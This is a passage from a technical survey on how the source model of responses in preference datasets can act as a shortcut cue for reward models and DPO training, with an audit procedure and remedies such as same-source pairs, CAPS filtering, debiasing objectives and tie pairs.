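*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, suggests that this distance matters by itself. DPO on a model's own outputs improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. With data from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The pipeline still used a single generator, so a difference between generators probably doesn't explain the smaller gains. *CroCo* didn't measure harmful compliance, but it shows why comparing "own" with "GPT-4o" can't establish what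 a generator cue does.

### The quality of the chosen answers

Swapping the generator usually changes how good the answers are. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works. They sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by their Skywork reward model scores, trained a Tulu model on different combinations of them and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

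When the best of the five responses was the chosen one, the win rate was 33.6% with the second best as the rejected response and 36.5% with the worst. When the worst response was the rejected one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response went from second worst to best. In a further test, widening the gap to the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

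This explains why mixed-source data often works, since a strong model's answers are useful examples and the source of the rejected answers matters less. It does not fit the safety result well, because answers from GPT-4o led to some of the highest compliance rates there. The explanation could still hold if GPT-4o's answers were better in general without being safer than the model's own, but Pan and colleagues ran no safety tests.

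They tested something close to the harmful design. They started with data from other models and mixed in 10% rejected responses from the model being trained. When the chosen responses were high quality, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Using some of a model's own answers as bad examples can therefore help, at least with ordinary conversation.

Pan and colleagues measure quality with a Skywork model, and Zhu and colleagues found the largest overvaluation in another model of that series. Pan and colleagues' measure could therefore partly reflect a preference for certain generators, as could the scores from the reward models in this section.

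Their theory, meanwhile, supports the concern about generators. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and Llama every rejected one. The ratio is then the text's probability under GPT-4o divided by its probability under Llama, the same quantity one would use to decide which model wrote it. In this ideal case, DPO rewards a text for looking like GPT-4o's and unlike Llama's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, a response 1.5 times as probable under GPT-4o as under Llama is upweighted by a factor of about 58.

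The ratio reflects every difference between the two models, including real differences in quality and safety. If GPT-4o refused harmful requests more often than Llama did, the ideal policy would refuse them more often too. In practice, the trained policy may still learn only the easiest differences.

### Training on the first half of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that most of what preference training uses is near the beginning of a response. They cut every response in a dataset to a fixed share of its length, trained reward models on the remainder and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The accuracies, in percent, were:

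| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

DPO gave a similar result. Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 21.5% without DPO training, 24.9% after training on full Skywork responses, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response.

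A generator cue would produce this pattern, since stock openings identify chat models well. Ordinary differences in quality would too, because the first half of an answer often shows whether the writer understood the question. The last row of the table favours the quality explanation. People wrote the responses in SHP, so no language model's signature separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, yet half of each response was enough there too.

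The finding helps explain how safety training can stay shallow. An answer's first words often show whether it refuses or complies, so changing how a model begins its answers could greatly affect compliance. The finding doesn't explain why GPT-4o's answers did worse than the model's own. Truncation also doesn't remove all the simple cues, because the first half of the longer response is still longer than the first half of the shorter one.

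### The size of the effect and the missing experiment

Reward models in use appear to prefer particular styles only slightly on average, but there are large exceptions. A typical model's style is associated with about 1% of the variance in reward ranks, and reward models favour the base model only slightly. But one overvalued generator can win 79% of the time when it would be expected to win 42%. Because a policy in training will move toward whatever scores well, the averages are weak reassurance for a developer whose policy happens to write in the favoured style.

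The DPO results are much larger, at around 40 percentage points of harmful compliance, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to the generator. A good part of it could come from labels that ignore safety and from the distance between the training answers and the model's own writing. The evidence is strongest against labelling another source's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected without comparing them.

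Curci and colleagues have come closest to isolating the generator's effect. They held the prompts and the difference in quality fixed, then compared pairs from two models with judge-labeled pairs from a pool of models. They measured DPO's *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher implicit reward. It should have been about the same in both settings if DPO learned only from quality, but it differed by roughly 27%. They attribute this gap to features that depend on the generator, but the settings differed in both the number of generators and how the labels arose, so either could have contributed.

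A cleaner experiment would keep the quality labels identical and vary only which model wrote the chosen response and which wrote the rejected one. Maths problems would suit it because anyone can check the answers. Two models, A and B, would answer each problem until both had given a correct and an incorrect solution. Each pair would then use one model's correct solution as the chosen response and the other model's incorrect solution as the rejected one. A would write half of the correct solutions in one dataset, 80% in a second and all of them in a third.

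Preference pairs usually favor the stronger model's answer, but developers have also built pairs that favor the weaker model's. To train a reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a series of reasoning models, they paired good answers from a weaker model with bad answers from a stronger one. They could get the bad answers by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt.

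The test would pair a correct solution by B with an incorrect one by A on new problems. If the reward models trained on the three datasets did equally well, they would have learned correctness despite the cue. If accuracy fell as A's share rose, the drop would measure how much they relied on the generator. Repeating the experiment with A and B swapped would show whether A's solutions were simply better written. For DPO, neither A nor B should be the model being trained, so that its own text isn't always the rejected response.

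## Checking a preference dataset for generator cues

The six steps below combine methods from the studies of attribution and reward models with checks researchers use on other kinds of datasets. They are a suggested procedure, not an established standard.

1. Record the generator of every response.
2. Tabulate how often each generator beats each of the others.
3. Calculate how accurately one could guess the labels from the generators alone.
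4. Train a classifier to identify the generator from the text.
5. Train models to predict the labels from stripped text, such as shuffled words.
6. Test the trained reward model on pairs where knowing the generator doesn't help or points to the wrong response.

Steps 1 to 5 look for a usable cue in the data, and step 6 checks whether a reward model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes the same distinction. It counts an attribute as a data artifact if knowing it changes the probability of a label, but a trained model may rely on only some of the artifacts in its data.

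For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of responses from two models, A and B. Of these, 7,500 are mixed-source pairs, and A's response is chosen in 6,000 of them (80%). The other 2,500 are same-source pairs.

### Steps 1 to 3: guessing the label from the generator

The record for each response should include the exact model version, the instructions the model received and any later rewriting. It should also include how each label was assigned. If the developers used a rule such as "the larger model wins", the generator predicts every label, so there is no need to measure how well it does so.

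If a published dataset has no column for the generator and its documentation doesn't name the models, an investigator can collect new responses from the likely candidates and train an attribution classifier on them. However, the classifier's mistakes will make the generators' win rates look closer to even than they are. If generator A wins 80% of the mixed-source pairs and the classifier swaps the two generators in 10% of them, regardless of which response won, A's measured win rate will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

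The table of wins needs a count for every pair of generators. It also needs a separate version for each main subject, because opposite patterns in maths and programming can cancel out in the total.

Step 3 turns this table into a single figure. Someone who knew only the generators would always pick A's response in a mixed-source pair and toss a coin for a same-source pair. They would be right in

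$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 72.5\%$$

of cases. A reward model has to recognize the generators from the text. If the text reveals which side is A's 97% of the time, picking that side is right in 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 78.2% of the mixed-source pairs, and the total falls to about 71%.

Similar tests have exposed flaws in other datasets. In natural language inference, a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another, yet programs that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news collection, runs the equivalent test with metadata alone. It treats success on this test as a sign that the benchmark deserves scrutiny, regardless of the model being evaluated.

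With many generators, the investigator should pick the favourite in each pairing using one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. A pool of 17 models, like UltraFeedback's, has 136 possible pairings. With only ten comparisons per pairing, choosing the more frequent winner would appear 62% accurate on the same data even if every label were decided by coin toss.

If the figure is close to 50% in every subject, a reward model would gain little from learning to recognize the generator. If it is 72.5%, the reward model could gain a lot, but this doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because A's responses may have been better in most of the pairs they won.

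### Steps 4 and 5: what the text reveals

The most relevant measure for the classifier in step 4 is how often it matches both responses in a mixed-source pair to the correct sources, since this is the 97% used in the calculation above. The pretrained network that the reward model starts from is a good choice of encoder, since a weaker one could miss patterns that the reward model can use.

The results of steps 3 and 4 only make sense together, because if all the generators win equally often, recognizing them doesn't help predict the labels. If one generator wins 80% of its comparisons but even a strong classifier can't tell its responses from the others, a reward model probably can't use the imbalance either.

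In step 5, the investigator looks for simple features that predict the label directly. They train three models to predict which response was chosen, one using responses with their words shuffled, one using only the formatting, and one using only the first few tokens. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does something similar for benchmarks in which a model chooses between two answers. It tries to predict the right answer from six surface features of the answer text, and offers a way to remove questions where those features give the answer away.

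High accuracy on stripped text doesn't prove that a dataset contains a generator cue. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on only the first 10% of each UltraFeedback response, the models still picked the chosen response 70.5% of the time, averaged over four kinds of label, compared with 88% for full responses. That accuracy may not come from generator cues, because an opening can also reflect the response's quality.

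Same-source pairs help separate these explanations. If bold type predicts the label in mixed-source pairs but not in same-source pairs, it probably does so because one generator uses more of it. If it predicts the label equally well in both, the annotators may like bold type.

It also helps to plant a known cue and check that the procedure finds it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied human preferences for texts such as jokes, short stories and academic papers. They tested their search for misleading features by planting some, for example by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the jokes people liked and 15% of the others. Their tests detected all the planted features. The same method works with preference pairs. If 55% of chosen and 15% of rejected responses carry such a mark, picking the response with the mark, and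 guessing when both or neither has it, is right 70% of the time. A step 5 model whose input includes the mark should do at least that well.

### Step 6: testing the reward model

Suppose that a reward model trained on the example dataset agrees with 74% of the labels on held-out pairs. That is just above the 71% it could reach by recognizing the generators, which looks suspicious. But a reward model that ignores the generator could also score 74%. The table shows the accuracy of two imaginary reward models, in percent:

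| Pairs | Share of the dataset | Judges only quality | Judges mostly the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-source, A's response chosen | 60 | 74 | 97 |
| Mixed-source, B's response chosen | 15 | 74 | 3 |
| Same-source | 25 | 74 | 61 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 74 |

The overall score doesn't distinguish them, and neither does any test set with the same mix of pairs. The easiest mistake in this step is to test on a random sample held out from the training data, which always has that mix.

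The test should therefore change how often A wins. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, did this by adding "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varying how closely the phrase went with correct answers in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case. In a second experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. When this link changed, accuracy fell as low as 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

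To test for reliance on generator cues, the investigator can resample the mixed-source test pairs so that generator A wins 80%, 50% or 20% of them. The reward model that relies mostly on those cues would have accuracies of 78%, 50% and 22%, while the one that relies only on quality would stay at 74%.

#### When B's wins are labelling errors

Real results are harder to interpret than this table because labeling mistakes can make up a much larger share of B's wins than of A's. Suppose that A's response is better in 90% of the mixed-source pairs and that annotators get 10% of the labels wrong, whichever response is better. B's response is then chosen in 18% of the pairs, and half of those labels are mistakes. A perfect judge of quality would agree with about 99% of the labels when A won but only 50% when B won, so it would look biased toward A.

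The labels on the pairs that B won therefore need checking before the pairs are used, for example by using maths problems with known answers or asking new experts. With 200 checked pairs, the margin of error on the reward model's accuracy is about seven points either way. Accuracy far below 50% on these pairs is strong evidence that the reward model favours A for something other than quality. Accuracy only moderately lower than on A's wins is weaker evidence, because B may also have won by smaller margins.

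Two answers from the same model may be closer in quality than answers from two different models, so some drop in accuracy on same-source pairs is normal. Comparing the two kinds of pairs is fairer when their gaps in quality are similar, as judged by people or by an answer key.

#### Generators that the reward model hasn't seen

The last test uses responses from models that wrote none of the training data. A reward model that has learned only to prefer A's responses has no basis for choosing between two unfamiliar models, unless one of them writes like A. The classifier from step 4 can show which one is more like A. If that model also gives the better answers, the reward model could pass without judging quality, so the test should include enough pairs in which the other model's answer is better.

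The most useful new generator is the policy the developer plans to train, because the reward model will have to score its answers. A good score on the original dataset means little if the reward model ranks these answers inaccurately.

### Changing the pairs

Using only same-source pairs is the most direct remedy. Such pairs also produced the safest models in the DPO experiments in *More is Less* (Wang et al.), though possibly for other reasons.

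Another way to get such pairs is to damage a good response. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that pairs correct programs with copies that have had bugs added. Comments that mention the error were removed so that a reward model has to judge the code to find the broken version.

Same-source pairs have two limits. The chosen response can't be better than what their generator can produce. Training on these pairs also doesn't correct a reward model's existing bias toward a generator, such as a bias toward its base model's responses, because any bonus for a generator cancels out within each pair.

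A developer who wants to keep responses from several models can have one model rewrite them all in a single style. After ordinary paraphrasing, a newly trained classifier can still recognize the source of most responses, but a stricter rewrite that also changes the layout and order might hide more. The developer can measure how much of the cue is left by training a new classifier on the rewritten texts. Rewriting can also introduce errors or remove useful detail, so the old labels may no longer be right.

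Spangher and colleagues instead deleted the misleading features they could, such as signatures and web addresses, and controlled for the rest by comparing texts that share them or by subtracting their estimated effect from the model's score. When their model predicted which short stories readers would upvote, controlling for 70 such features lowered its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.74. The model had been using these features, but most of its success didn't depend on them.

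### Selecting pairs by an explicit criterion

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, propose choosing pairs that differ mainly in one stated quality. Their method, CAPS, begins with a criterion such as "cite primary sources" and works as follows:

1. A language model writes requests for which the criterion might matter, and a pool of models produces 20 responses to each.
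2. Two judges score every response from 1 to 10. The *rubric judge* sees the criterion and scores how well the response meets it. The *blind judge* doesn't see the criterion and scores overall quality. Both are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts.
3. CAPS keeps a request only if responses that meet the criterion also get higher scores from the blind judge. The average difference has to be between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations, which excludes both irrelevant criteria and trivially obvious differences.
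4. For each possible pair, CAPS compares the gap between the rubric judge's two scores, $\Delta_A$, with the gap between the blind judge's two scores, $\Delta_B$. The *attribution ratio* is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

5. Pairs with a ratio below 0.6 drop out. CAPS ranks the rest by the ratio multiplied by $\Delta_B$ and keeps up to five for each request.

In one of the paper's examples, a user requests several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion is that the alternatives be varied. The rubric judge gives the chosen response 9, and the blind judge gives it 10. The rejected response, whose suggestions are nearly identical, gets 5 and 9. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1. If the gaps were 2 and 4, the ratio would be 0.5 and CAPS would discard the pair, because most of the difference in quality seems to come from something other than the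 criterion.

Wang, Lu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of these pairs, and separately on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from a dataset called HelpSteer3. The scores were:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | HelpSteer3, 35,000 pairs | CAPS, 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
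| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

CAPS also did better on all four with the larger Qwen3-14B. But the two datasets have different requests, responses and labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the selection method caused the improvement. A better test compares ways of choosing pairs from the same responses. On IFBench, Qwen3-8B scored 29.7 with random pairs, 31.7 with the blind judge alone, 31.0 with the rubric judge alone and 35.0 with the full method. Without the attribution ratio, it scored 31.3. The selection seems to help, but each score comes from a single training run.

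#### Does CAPS remove generator cues?

Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that their filter protects against generator cues. If one model's style impresses the blind judge, $\Delta_B$ will grow but $\Delta_A$ won't, so the ratio will fall and the pair will drop out. They cite the safety results in *More is Less* as the problem this should prevent. But they don't measure the protection. They don't report how often each generator's response was the chosen one, whether a classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses, or whether harmful compliance changed.

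The argument also has gaps. The pool contains models of very different sizes, and the larger ones may meet most criteria more often. If one model nearly always cites sources and another rarely does, CAPS can produce pairs with a ratio of 1 in which the first model nearly always wins. A reward model could then learn to reward that model's style instead of citing sources. Relying on the ratio also means assuming that style affects only the blind judge. Since both judges are the same model, a bias toward a particular style could raise both scores and leave the ratio high.

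Anyone running CAPS could settle these doubts at almost no cost by counting each model's wins, because they know which model wrote each response. Creating the pairs is much more expensive. For their medical dataset, the researchers estimate 5.4 million judge calls and a total cost of $1,600 to $1,900 for about 2,000 pairs.

### Changing the training objective

A developer can also leave the pairs as they are and train the reward model to ignore certain features. PRISM, a method from Ye and colleagues, measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and adds a penalty when they correlate with the reward. The reward's correlations with length, tone and flattery fell to nearly zero. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 71.0% on RM-Bench, while the best earlier results in their comparison were 87.0% and 70.1%.

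Ng and colleagues train an encoder to split its representation of a text into a part that depends on a known cue and a part that doesn't. The reward model then uses only the second part. This raised worst-case accuracy from 47% to 63% in the planted-phrase experiment and from 31% to 60% in the shoe-review experiment.

Neither study used the generator as the feature to suppress. Unlike suppressing flattery, doing so could make the reward model ignore a real difference in quality. If A's answers are better than B's on average, an accurate reward model should give them a higher average score, but a penalty that removes the correlation between reward and generator would force the two averages to be equal.

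In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't require naming a cue. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, then use the decoder's error to adjust the reward model's training. They train the decoder on four responses to each prompt, three of them by different language models, so the habits of any one model should matter less. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But they designed the method to counter length and flattery, and a response can stay close to the prompt and still be wrong.

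*Ties* address the problem of real quality differences more directly. A tie is a pair of responses with the same content but different styles, and each style is chosen half the time. In the example dataset, the best bonus for A's style was 1.39 when the score depended only on the generator. Adding as many ties as there are mixed-source pairs would lower the style's overall win rate from 80% to 65%, and the best bonus to $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. The reward model can still learn from the original pairs that A's content is often better.

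In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that some ties help more than others. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so they suggest choosing the ties whose two versions differ most in score. This reduced reliance on the unwanted features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. Making the ties is the difficult part, because someone has to rewrite A's answer in B's style without changing its content.
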